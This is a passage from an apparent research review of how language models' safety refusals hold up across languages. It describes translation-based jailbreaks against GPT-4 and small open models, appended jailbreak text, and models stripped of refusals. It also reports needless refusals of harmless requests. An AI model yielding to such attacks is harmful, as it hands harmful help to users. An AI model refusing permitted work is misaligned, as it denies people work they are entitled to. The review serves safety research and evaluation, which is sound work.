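| Unsafe in at least one language | 44.76% | 27.30% |

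In English, ChatGPT gave two unsafe answers and GPT-4 gave three. Both models gave unsafe answers about three times as often in the low-resource languages as in the high-resource ones.

Bengali had a large effect on these averages. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 28.25% of the Bengali requests, so Swahili and Javanese averaged only about 8%, less than the medium-resource languages. Without Bengali, ChatGPT's rate would not rise steadily from high- to low-resource languages. GPT-4's results depend less on Bengali. Its rate in Bengali was 12.7%, and the other two low-resource languages averaged about 9%, still twice the medium-resource figure.

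The last row counts requests that got an unsafe answer in at least one language. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 86 of the 315 requests by this measure, but on average it did so in only about two languages per request. A request that got past GPT-4's safety training in Bengali was therefore likely to be unsuccessful in most of the other languages.

The rates also depend heavily on which requests the researchers choose. In the smaller trial, they had given ChatGPT only the 15 requests from OpenAI's report, which were designed to get past safeguards, in 30 languages. The average unsafe rate rose from about 11% in high-resource languages to 55% in low-resource ones, far above the 4% and 15% in the main test. An unsafe rate for one language therefore means little without the English rate for the same requests.

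Translation quality seems to matter less. When the researchers replaced the human translations with machine translations, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate outside English rose only from 10.19% to 11.15%. This is relevant to the many other studies that rely on machine translation.

Deng and colleagues also tested what happens when a user deliberately adds an English text written to defeat the model's safeguards. GPT-4 then gave unsafe responses 28.25% of the time in English and 40.71% of the time on average in the other languages. For ChatGPT, the rates were 72.06% and 80.92%. The added text raised the rates much more than the change of language did, and the rates no longer rose clearly as languages became less common online.

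### When a model neither refuses nor answers

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) used machine translation to test the same version of GPT-4 on 520 harmful requests. GPT-4 answered under 1% of the requests in English and 53% in Zulu. When each request was tried in four low-resource languages, GPT-4 answered 79% of the requests in at least one of those languages.

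They counted replies as unclear if they were neither an answer nor a refusal. The table shows eight of the thirteen languages they tested. Its last column is calculated from the other figures and leaves out the unclear replies.

| Language | Answered | Refused | Unclear | Answered, as a share of clear replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96% | 99.04% | 0.00% | 1% |
| Italian | 0.58% | 99.23% | 0.19% | 1% |
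| Hindi | 6.54% | 91.92% | 1.54% | 7% |
| Bengali | 13.27% | 80.77% | 5.96% | 14% |
| Guarani | 15.96% | 18.27% | 65.77% | 47% |
| Hmong | 28.85% | 4.62% | 66.53% | 86% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.08% | 45.19% | 11.73% | 49% |
| Zulu | 53.08% | 17.12% | 29.80% | 76% |

The 79% figure is an any-language score for the last four languages in the table. No single language came close to it. If success in one language had nothing to do with success in another, the four rates would combine to

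1 − (0.840 × 0.712 × 0.569 × 0.469) = 84%

The actual score is only slightly lower, so whether GPT-4 answered a request in one of these languages had little to do with whether it answered the same request in another. When it answered a request in at least one of the four languages, it did so in about 1.8 of them on average. As with knowledge, part of such a score may come from having more attempts. Yong and colleagues took one reply per language with the randomness turned off, so their results don't show how many requests GPT-4 would have answered after four differently worded attempts in Zulu.

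About two-thirds of GPT-4's replies in Hmong and Guarani were unclear. The model often named the language of the request or translated the request into English instead of responding. It also repeated phrases until the text became meaningless, or misunderstood a word, such as by taking "script" to mean a stage play.

Because of these unclear replies, GPT-4 refused 94 percentage points fewer requests in Hmong than in English but answered only 28 points more. Of its clear replies in Hmong, 86% were answers, compared with about half in Scots Gaelic, which GPT-4 evidently handled much better. The low number of answers in Hmong therefore isn't a sign of good safety training.

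When GPT-4 did answer in low-resource languages, its answers were often coherent and on topic when translated back into English, but Yong and colleagues found them less detailed than the harmful answers that a well-known English jailbreak produced.

#### Do the two studies agree?

GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to about 10% of requests in the low-resource languages that Deng and colleagues tested, but answered between 16% and 53% in those that Yong and colleagues tested. The choice of languages probably explains most of the difference. Yong and colleagues used Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani, which have very little text online, and they class Bengali as medium-resource, while Deng and colleagues class it as low-resource.

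The two studies found similar rates in the languages they both tested. The rates were 12.7% and 13.3% for Bengali, 3.5% and 2.7% for Chinese, and almost identical for English. The studies used different requests and translation methods, so this agreement makes it less likely that either result is an artifact of the test.

The gap did not affect every language even in 2023. In the test by Yong and colleagues, GPT-4 refused slightly more requests in Italian than in English. It complied with fewer than 15% of harmful requests in each of the eight high- and medium-resource languages, and the large failures occurred only in the four low-resource languages.

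### Somali in small open models

*SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, May 2026) provides more recent figures for Somali, which has 15 to 20 million native speakers but little text online. The test pairs 100 harmful requests in English with Somali translations that Dahir, a native speaker, verified. Half of the requests come from AdvBench, which Yong and colleagues also used, and half from HarmBench, another standard safety test. They cover seven areas, including privacy, self-harm, hate speech and cybersecurity.

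Dahir ran four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on a local computer. Each model received an English instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, followed by a request in English or Somali. A version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified each reply as a refusal, an answer or unclear. There were 100 requests per language, so the numbers below are also percentages.

| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Answered in English | Answered in Somali | Unclear in Somali |
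|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 7 | 0 | 12 | 81 |
| Aya 23 8B | 83 | 5 | 17 | 4 | 91 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 4 | 71 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 60 | 0 | 10 | 30 |

The refusal gap between English and Somali ranged from 40 points for Gemma to 93 for Llama, too large for chance to explain. Across the four models, there were 288 cases in which a model refused a request only in English and six in which it refused only in Somali.

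The number of harmful answers changed much less. The four models together answered 21 requests in English and 30 in Somali. Llama and Gemma answered more in Somali, Qwen answered the same number, and Aya answered fewer. Dahir reread the 30 Somali answers and found only nine coherent passages written mainly in Somali, all from Gemma. The others included short assertions, technical text in mixed languages, and badly broken Somali.

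#### Harmless requests in Somali

Dahir also gave the models 50 harmless requests to test whether they could hold a normal conversation in Somali. Gemma gave helpful replies to 32% of them, Llama and Aya to 2% each, and Qwen to none. So for Llama, Aya and Qwen, most of the refusal gap probably reflects a general inability to write useful replies in Somali.

Aya refused 34% of the harmless Somali requests but only 5% of the harmful ones. Dahir labelled the harmless set by hand, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they provide no evidence that harmful content triggered Aya's refusals. Somali is not among the 23 languages that Aya's developer lists as supported.

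Gemma's results are the most informative about safety because it gave a clear reply to 70 of the harmful requests. It refused 60 of these, or 86%, compared with 100% in English. Leaving out the unclear replies reduces its refusal gap from 40 points to 14, which is still substantial. The true effect of language on Gemma's tendency to comply is uncertain, because it could be more likely to give unclear replies to some kinds of request than to others.

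The study has other weaknesses. Dahir alone verified the translations, checked a sample of the judge's labels, and labelled the 34 replies that the judge declined to classify. The English requests come from widely used tests, so they or similar requests may have been in the models' training data, while the Somali versions almost certainly were not. This difference could explain part of the gap. Three of the models also ran in compressed form, which may harm their Somali more than their English.

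All four models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the best open models of 2026, which are much larger. The results are more relevant to small models that people run on their own computers or build into cheap applications.

### A review of 50 studies

A literature review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, August 2026), also concludes that models are still safer in some languages than in others. It covers 50 of the roughly 1,500 papers found in a search of three databases.

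The evidence is weaker for leading models than this conclusion suggests, because several of the most striking figures in the review by Lemofouet and colleagues describe old models. These include the 79% from Yong and colleagues, the threefold difference from Deng and colleagues, and success rates of 67% for GPT-3.5 and 40% for GPT-4 when a request mixes languages. The review also doesn't combine the studies' results into a single rate for each year, so it can't show whether the gap has shrunk.

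According to the review, a 2026 test by Pattnayak and Chowdhuri in 12 South Asian languages found that models were still less safe in languages with less available text. It also found that asking models to reply in a fixed format produced more refusals without preventing more harmful answers, so a high refusal count doesn't always mean better protection.

Lemofouet and colleagues also found that most tests consist of translated English requests. These can show whether a model treats the same request differently in two languages, but they don't cover dangers left out of the English originals. In one case they cite, Inuwa-Dutse (2025) found that GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, gave answers in Hausa that described toxic local products as safe for people. A refusal rate would not capture this kind of failure, because a user asking about such a product may have no harmful intent and should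 get a correct warning, not a refusal.

African languages have fewer safety tests than the languages of other multilingual regions. The review lists a 2026 test of refusals in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala, as well as a collection based on African safety policies.

### Claude's refusals by language

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model and its safety tests, reports results in seven languages: English, Arabic, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The tests covered 15 areas, such as weapons and self-harm, and included harmless questions on sensitive topics.

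The table compares Opus 4.6 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model. The first two columns show how often each model gave a harmless reply to a harmful request, so higher is better. The last two show how often it refused a harmless request, so lower is better.

| Language | Harmless replies, Sonnet 4.5 | Harmless replies, Opus 4.6 | Needless refusals, Sonnet 4.5 | Needless refusals, Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
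| English | 98.60% | 99.11% | 0.04% | 0.37% |
| Arabic | 98.19% | 99.87% | 0.07% | 1.09% |
| French | 98.46% | 99.72% | 0.09% | 0.54% |
| Hindi | 97.92% | 99.78% | 0.13% | 1.06% |
| Korean | 97.09% | 99.72% | 0.08% | 0.82% |
| Mandarin | 97.34% | 99.64% | 0.14% | 0.56% |
| Russian | 98.04% | 99.61% | 0.06% | 0.35% |

Sonnet 4.5 did best in English, though the differences were small. It gave a harmful reply to 2.91% of requests in Korean, about twice the rate in English. Opus 4.6 did slightly worse in English than in every other language. Anthropic gives no margins of error for individual languages, so differences of a tenth of a point may be due to chance.

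Opus 4.6 also refused harmless requests more often in some languages. In Arabic and Hindi it refused only about 1% of them, but that was nearly three times the English rate. These two languages also had the highest rates of harmless replies, which suggests that the model was slightly more cautious in them overall, and not necessarily better at recognising harm. But in Russian it gave more harmless replies than in English without refusing more harmless requests.

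#### Easy tests and harder ones

Anthropic says recent models get almost everything right on the standard tests, so it created harder versions in which harmful requests were less explicit and harmless ones came with long justifications. Opus 4.6 did well on these too, but Anthropic ran them only in English.

Standard tests can miss large weaknesses. In English, Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.04% of ordinary harmless requests but 8.50% of harder harmless ones. A model could have a similar weakness in Hindi or Korean despite a near-perfect score on the standard test.

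#### Later Claude models

The results for later models are less detailed. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), reports minimal differences between the same seven languages and almost no refusals of harmless requests in any of them, but does not give the individual rates.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, again covers these seven languages but combines them into a single rate. Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 94.67% of harmful requests without a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer adds to every conversation. With the system prompt used on Anthropic's website, the rate was 99.53%. Anthropic says most of the shortfall compared with its previous release, Claude Opus 5, came from questions about illegal drugs.

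A combined rate can hide a gap between languages. If each language made up a seventh of the requests, six languages at 95.5% and one at just under 90% would also average 94.67%. The results for harmless requests are more certain. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 refused 0% of them across the seven languages combined, so it can't have refused a meaningful share in any one language. On the website, it refused 0.34%.

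#### Languages missing from the results

The seven languages include several with hundreds of millions of speakers, and Hindi first appeared in the card for Opus 4.6. But Anthropic's results leave out Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, the low-resource languages in which Deng and colleagues found the highest rates for GPT-4, and the four languages in which Yong and colleagues found the highest rates for that model. They include no language that originated in sub-Saharan Africa, such as Somali or Hausa.

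Adding languages such as Hmong or Somali to Anthropic's test would require reporting unclear replies separately, as Yong and colleagues and Dahir did. Anthropic defines a harmless reply as one that does not facilitate the requested harm, so a meaningless reply would pass. By that definition, Aya would have scored 83% in English and 96% in Somali in Dahir's test, even though it was almost useless in Somali. This is unlikely to affect Anthropic's published figures much, because Claude presumably writes sensible replies in all seven languages tested.

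### Has the gap closed?

The gap in refusals between English and other widely used languages may well have closed for leading models, at least for direct requests. The strongest evidence is Opus 4.6's separate rates for each language. In Hindi, GPT-4 answered 6.5% of harmful requests in 2023, and Opus 4.6 gave harmful replies to 0.2%, although the requests were different and probably not equally difficult. In languages such as Italian, there was little or no gap to close. But the recent figures all come from one developer's tests of its own models, and GPT-4's 2023 results are too old to be good evidence about OpenAI's current models.

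The gap had not closed in the small open-weight models that Dahir tested. A small gap in an open model would not necessarily be reassuring, because developers differ in how much safety training they provide, and a model with little of it may rarely refuse in any language. Deng and colleagues found that Vicuna, an early open model without safety training, gave unsafe answers to 57% of requests in English.

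It is too early to say that the gap has closed for any group of models in the languages with the least text online. The high rates for leading models in Zulu and Scots Gaelic are three years old, and Anthropic's newer figures don't cover these languages. Better language skills alone may not solve the problem. Gemma was the best of Dahir's four models at Somali and refused more harmful requests than the others, but it also wrote all nine of the coherent harmful answers. As models learn to write better Somali, their unclear replies could become refusals or usable harmful answers, depending on how well their safety training carries over.

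## Why does refusal learned mostly in English carry over unevenly?

The mismatch that Deng and colleagues blame for weak refusals outside English is an example of what *Jailbroken* (2023) calls mismatched generalisation, where a model has abilities that its safety training never reached. Another example is Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. Large models had learned it in pre-training and followed requests written in it without the caution they showed in plain English. *Jailbroken* treats this as a reason to doubt how far safety training extends to other languages.

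The hypothesis predicts weaker refusals outside English but doesn't explain what goes wrong inside the model. The model could misunderstand the request, understand it without recognising it as harmful, or recognise the harm and answer anyway. Research from 2026 suggests that small open models often recognise harm without acting on it. They also seem to recognise it less reliably in some languages with very little text.

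### Harm that a model detects but does not act on

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three open models on harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of the harmful requests in ten high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). In those six, they refused only 9.8% of the harmless requests.

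To find out whether the models had recognised the harm, the researchers recorded their internal states at the end of each request, before any reply. For each model, they averaged the states for harmful requests in the high-resource languages and subtracted the average for harmless ones:

harmfulness direction = average state for harmful requests − average state for harmless requests

A request's harmfulness score is how far the model's internal state for that request lies along this direction. The researchers then scored requests in the other languages, which they hadn't used to calculate the direction. They measured how often a random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance in all of them, including Amharic, in which Qwen2.5-7B refused only 4.4% of the harmful requests.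 As with facts, a model can encode a request's harmfulness without reflecting it in its reply.

However, harmful requests scored lower in the low-resource languages. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 5, and that harmful requests score around 8 in English and 4 in Khmer, while harmless ones score around 2 and 1. The scores separate the two groups in both languages, but the model answers the harmful requests in Khmer because they score below 5.

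A probe can also detect information that the model never uses, so Aziz and colleagues tested whether the direction affects refusals. When they added a multiple of the direction to the models' internal states, the models refused more often in the low-resource languages. These languages needed a larger multiple than the high-resource ones to reach their highest refusal rate, as expected from their lower scores.

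Adding the signal to every request would also make a model refuse harmless ones. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to detect harmful requests from the model's internal state. They strengthened the signal for those requests and removed it for the rest. The table shows the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones, in percentage points, averaged over the six low-resource languages.

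| Model | Unchanged | Classifier trained on high-resource languages | With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

With the extra examples, the models refused 67.2% of harmful requests and 12.7% of harmless ones. Their accuracy on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

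The remaining failures differed by model. In Gemma, 94% were harmful requests that the classifier had judged harmless. In Qwen, 68% were requests that the classifier had correctly judged harmful but that the model still didn't refuse after the researchers strengthened the signal. Llama's failures were about evenly split between the two types. The title's term "action failures" therefore fits Qwen better than Gemma.

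### Recognising harm or recognising a topic?

The harmless requests in this test were ordinary instructions, which differ from harmful requests in topic and style as well as in harm. A probe could score well by noticing that a request mentions weapons. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, therefore repeated the comparison with XSTest, a set of harmful requests and harmless ones that sound similar. A typical harmless request of this kind asks how to kill a frozen computer program. (Balani and Panda at one point describe the harmful requests as safe, apparently by mistake.)

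They trained a probe on English requests and tested it in nine other languages. The table shows some results for Qwen2.5-7B, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1.

| Language | Ordinary harmless requests | Harmless requests that sound harmful |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

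The probe worked almost perfectly in every language with ordinary harmless requests. With the similar-sounding ones, it still worked in French but was barely better than guessing in Amharic. A second model, Aya Expanse 8B, gave similar results.

Poor translation could be part of the reason, since Balani and Panda used machine translation. They checked it by translating the requests back into English and comparing them with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese did about equally well on this check, but the probe's score fell by 0.208 in Telugu, compared with 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. However, the check could miss the errors that matter most. For example, a literal Telugu translation of the question about the frozen program might be about killing, and translating it back would restore the harmless English sentence.

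How a model splits text into tokens may matter too. For each word of the English original, Qwen uses about eight tokens in Telugu and about one in Mandarin. Languages with more tokens per word tended to have larger drops in score, but Hindi uses more than five and its score fell by only 0.069. Nine languages are too few to separate this effect from that of the amount of training text.

The two studies are compatible if the harm signal in low-resource languages is weak but not absent. In Swahili, the probe still ranked a harmful request above a similar-sounding harmless one 79% of the time. In Amharic, these models may fail to recognise much of the harm. A weak signal also makes the repair by Aziz and colleagues less reassuring. If a classifier can't distinguish killing a program from killing a person, strengthening the signal will produce needless refusals. The harmless requests in their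 test would rarely reveal this problem, because few sound dangerous.

### Do languages share a refusal direction?

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) calculated directions in much the same way and tested their effect on refusals in 14 languages. A direction from one language in which the model refused reliably also controlled refusals in the other languages, and the directions from different languages were roughly parallel. The paper attributes weak refusals outside English to the model's poor internal separation of harmful and harmless requests. Aziz and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete.

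Ivanova (2026) writes in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* that Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language among the 14, and repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse, before and after strengthening the English direction. The last column measures how clearly harmful and harmless requests separate into clusters inside the model, with higher values meaning clearer separation.

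| Language | Not refused | Not refused, English direction strengthened | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | not reported | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |

These rates count every reply that isn't a refusal, so some of the Tajik and Bashkir replies may have been garbled rather than harmful. The English direction still restored refusals to about half of the requests in both languages, which suggests that the model can refuse in them if the signal is strong enough.

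Directions calculated from Belarusian requests also worked well in most of the other languages. Those calculated from Bashkir and Tajik requests had no reliable effect, even in their own language. Ivanova concludes that languages share a direction to different degrees. The signal may also sit in a different layer in some languages. In Bashkir, the direction was closest to the English one several layers after the point where the experiment measured it.

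The Tajik result is surprising because Tajik and Persian speakers can largely understand each other. But Tajik is written in the Cyrillic alphabet and Persian in the Arabic one. Facts transfer poorly between scripts, and refusals might too, but testing this would require the same Tajik requests in both alphabets. The experiment also covers only one model, and people who knew related languages, rather than native speakers, checked its machine translations.

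#### Weak signals in four African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) found less evidence of a shared direction. They measured how much of the English difference between harmful and harmless requests remained in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For example, if the two groups lie 10 units apart along the English direction in English and 1 unit apart in Hausa, Hausa retains 10% of the difference.

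In the three models with full reported figures, the share was always below 10% except for Swahili in Llama, where it was 27%. Native speakers had also rewritten the translated requests to fit local culture, for example by using local expressions. This made little difference, so unnatural phrasing in the translations is probably not the main cause.

A model with a low share may still be able to tell the two groups apart. Groups whose averages are only 1 unit apart don't overlap if every score is less than half a unit from its group's average. But several results were negative, meaning that harmful requests scored lower than harmless ones on average. One was for Swahili in Qwen2.5, a language and model family in which Aziz and colleagues found good separation. The two studies used different requests, and one calculated its direction from English alone while the other used ten languages. Either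 difference could explain the conflicting results, and running both methods on the same requests would show which does.

### From recognising harm to writing a refusal

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) traced what happens after a model detects harm. They studied Sarvam-30B, an open model built for English and Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They tested it in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. They paired each harmful request with a closely matched harmless one, so a difference in topic is less likely to explain the results than in the study by Aziz and colleagues.

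In the middle layers, the harmfulness directions were nearly the same in all six languages. Their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was about 0.90 between English and the Indian languages and 0.95 among the Indian languages. But the signal was stronger in English.

The model's internal state also changed when it refused instead of answering. This change was largest in the last layers and almost unrelated to the harmfulness direction, with a similarity of at most 0.10 in any layer. Detecting harm and refusing therefore seem to be largely separate processes, so the model can detect harm and still fail to refuse.

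The late layers also differ more between languages. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. For each language, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts whose use was most closely linked to harmful requests. In the middle of the network, English shared five to seven of its ten with each Indian language. In the last layer it shared zero to two, no more than expected by chance. Safety training in English may therefore adjust experts that the model hardly uses for harmful requests in Tamil. This would explain the gap, but the evidence so far is only correlational.

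The link between detecting harm and refusing seems to strengthen as the model writes. The effect of adding the harmfulness direction once, in a middle layer, faded within about two layers. Adding it again for every token of the reply made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only 4% of the harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same size made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests.

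A second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, showed the same pattern, with experts shared in the middle but not at the end. It complied with 28% of harmful requests in the Indian languages and 7% in English. Kompella and Mahajan ran it with its thinking mode off, so they couldn't check whether its refusals build up over a longer response in the same way. Sarvam-30B also had far more training in Tamil and Bengali than most models have in Amharic or Bashkir, and it probably recognises harm in Tamil and Bengali more easily than those models do in Amharic or Bashkir.

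### Separating the causes with item response theory

Examining internal states requires access to a model's weights, which rules out the leading commercial models. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) instead analysed commercial models' replies using item response theory. This method from educational testing uses the pattern of right and wrong answers in an exam to estimate the pupils' ability separately from the difficulty of the questions. Here, models take the place of pupils, harmful requests take the place of questions, and a safe reply counts as a right answer.

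Zhang and colleagues used the 315 requests in ten languages that Deng and colleagues had collected. They tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them at four levels of randomness, which made 61 configurations. With ten replies to each request in each language, they collected about 1.9 million replies. Their formula is

probability of a safe reply = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

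The function σ turns any number into a probability, so that 0 becomes 50% and 2 becomes 88%. The other symbols are:

- θ, how safe the model is in general
- δ, how much safer or less safe that model is in this language
- β, how hard the request is to handle safely in English
- γ, how much harder the language makes requests in general
- τ, how much harder this particular request is in this language
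- α, how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones

For English, δ, γ and τ are zero, so a model with a θ of 2 would have an 88% chance of replying safely to a request with a β of 0 and an α of 1. If δ is −0.3, γ is 0.2 and τ is 0.5 in Swahili, the total falls from 2 to 1 and the chance of a safe reply falls to 73%. A raw unsafe rate would show only the 15-point change, while the formula also shows that half of the fall from 2 to 1 is specific to this request.

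#### Models that are least safe in English

English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Grok gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. OpenAI's models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would suggest. On a second set of requests, compiled by other researchers, English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53, though not all were from the same models.

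This doesn't fit a simple version of mismatched generalisation. If models learned to refuse in English and the habit spread only partly to other languages, English should always be the safest. A check of Grok's replies found signs that it had misunderstood the Bengali requests in only 2.2% of cases, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main explanation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may balance safety and helpfulness differently, but they haven't tested this.

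#### Requests that are harder in one language

Unusually hard requests were more common in the languages with the least text. τ was larger than the language's general effect for 44% of requests in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The requests with the highest τ often concerned theft, weapons and other physical harms.

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. It mattered in a few extreme cases, such as a translation that turned hot-wiring a car into warming one. Native speakers examined 30 well-translated requests with extreme τ values and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American institution.

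Models also answered the same request less consistently in low-resource languages, which resembles the findings on weakly recalled facts. A single reply per request is therefore a less reliable test of safety in Javanese than in English.

The formula describes where failures occur but not what causes them inside a model. A high τ could mean that a model doesn't detect the harm in a request, or that it does and answers anyway. The values also depend on using English as the reference. When the researchers used other languages instead, the lists of the 100 most affected requests overlapped only partly. The number of configurations that were least safe in English was more stable, at 19 to 22 whichever reference they used.

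### Does safety training in a few languages help the others?

In 2023, Deng and colleagues tested a fix in which ChatGPT generated its own training data. It wrote 50 example exchanges in English, 30% about unsafe requests and the rest about ordinary ones, and translated them into nine other languages. Further training on the resulting 500 examples cut ChatGPT's average rate of unsafe responses outside English from 10.19% to 3.95%. When users added text written to defeat the safeguards, the rate fell from 80.92% to 60.00%.

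A larger share of safety examples made the model safer but less accurate on tests of general ability. Deng and colleagues suspect that the refusals in the training data were too brief and that fuller explanations might reduce this loss of accuracy. They trained and tested the model in the same languages, so the experiment doesn't show whether the training would help in other languages.

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested this with RefusEU, a dataset of harmful requests in 12 European languages. Each request comes with a refusal and a harmful answer, and training adjusts the model to prefer the refusal. To see what the new training added, they started from versions of Llama 3.1 that other developers had already modified to remove refusals. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies, averaged over six high-resource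 languages and six that the researchers class as low-resource.

| Training | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 59.77 | 58.99 | 67.17 | 68.69 |
| English only | 1.76 | 3.29 | 1.17 | 9.06 |
| Six high-resource languages | 2.56 | 3.85 | 0.59 | 5.18 |
| All twelve languages | 1.06 | 5.98 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| All except English | 1.36 | 2.89 | 1.17 | 2.86 |
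| Meta's original model | 2.02 | 18.49 | 1.61 | 4.42 |

English training alone removed most of the harmful replies in every language, but the larger model still gave harmful replies to 19.8% of requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. Training in all twelve languages reduced these rates to 1.5% and 0.7%. The twelve-language set was also twelve times as large as the English one, so part of the improvement may come from the additional examples.

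Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that balanced training in all twelve languages works best, but their results support this only for the larger model. In the smaller model, English-only training left fewer harmful replies in the low-resource languages than training in all twelve did.

They also trained the smaller model in one language at a time. Each run reduced harmful replies in all twelve languages, though by different amounts. After training in English, the model gave harmful replies to 6% of requests in Latvian. After training in Latvian, it still gave harmful replies to 35% of requests in English, down from 75%. Training carried over well between closely related languages. After training in Spanish, for example, the model gave harmful replies to only 1.9% of requests in Portuguese.

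These results may overstate how well refusals transfer, because the starting models had previously been able to refuse. The new training may have partly restored that ability, which could also be why training in English worked so well.

Average accuracy on a multilingual exam of general knowledge fell by at most about 0.3 points in either model. But the smaller model often stopped replying in the user's language. English-only training cut its share of replies in the right language by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. Its writing also became less fluent and less correct, especially in the low-resource languages. The larger model almost always replied in the right language, however it was trained.

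All twelve languages are European, and the low-resource group includes Polish, which Aziz and colleagues class as high-resource. For languages with much less text, the closest evidence comes from their classifier. They gave it examples in one low-resource language and tested how well it recognised harmful requests in that language and in others. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemma averaged 0.912 in the language of the examples and 0.908 in the others, so the examples helped about equally across languages. The figures were 0.843 and 0.792 for Qwen, and 0.804 and 0.628 for Llama. A few examples in Khmer may therefore help one model recognise harm in Swahili but help another much less.

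## What can a knowledge test run only in English get wrong?

A test run only in English can understate what a model knows, because the model may recall a fact better in another language or decline to state it in English. Poor recall in English is usually a small problem for widely documented facts, since English tends to be a model's strongest language, but it is a bigger problem for local facts. A developer who uses English text to remove facts from a model, and then checks the result in English, may also miss much of what remains. Very little published evidence covers dangerous technical knowledge in languages other than English.

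### Two ways to miss a fact

Testers often take a low score as a sign of ignorance. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), for example, presents multiple-choice questions on topics related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and argues that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use.

A test run only in English can miss facts that a model has stored but doesn't state in English. Calderon and colleagues found that leading models could not directly recall about a quarter to a third of the facts they had stored. But testers may not need another language to find these facts. For English questions about widely known facts, other languages added only about three points to what repeated attempts in English had already revealed.

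When a model states a fact in another language but not in English, it may have failed to recall the fact in English, as with the dubbing actor's name in the hypothetical test about Germany, or it may have declined to state it, as with the cough syrup dose.

Testers can avoid refusals by using a version of the model without safety training, or one modified to stop refusing, like those Krasnodębska and colleagues started from. Such a version would probably state the dose in English, but it would still get the dubbing actor wrong because removing refusals doesn't improve recall.

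Refusals can also lower scores on harmless questions. Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) found in *MultiLoKo* that the basic version of Llama 3.1 405B got 34.3% of their local questions right, while the chat version got 27.7%. They attribute part of such differences to needless refusals and part to chat models ignoring the required answer format. The basic version also saw five worked examples first, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of refusals.

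### A thousand questions in two languages

Suppose a tester asks a model the same 1,000 questions in English and in a second language. In English the model declines to answer 300 and gets 70% of the rest right. In the second language it declines 100 and gets 60% of the rest right.

| | English | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 300 | 100 |
| Right | 490 | 540 |
| Wrong | 210 | 360 |
| Score | 49% | 54% |
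| Right, as a share of questions answered | 70% | 60% |

The score combines two quantities:

score = share of questions answered × accuracy on those questions

This gives scores of 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% for English and 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% for the second language. The model's answers are less accurate in the second language, and it scores higher there only because it declines 200 fewer questions. A tester who looked only at the scores would conclude that the model knows more in that language. Testers therefore need to count declined and wrong answers separately.

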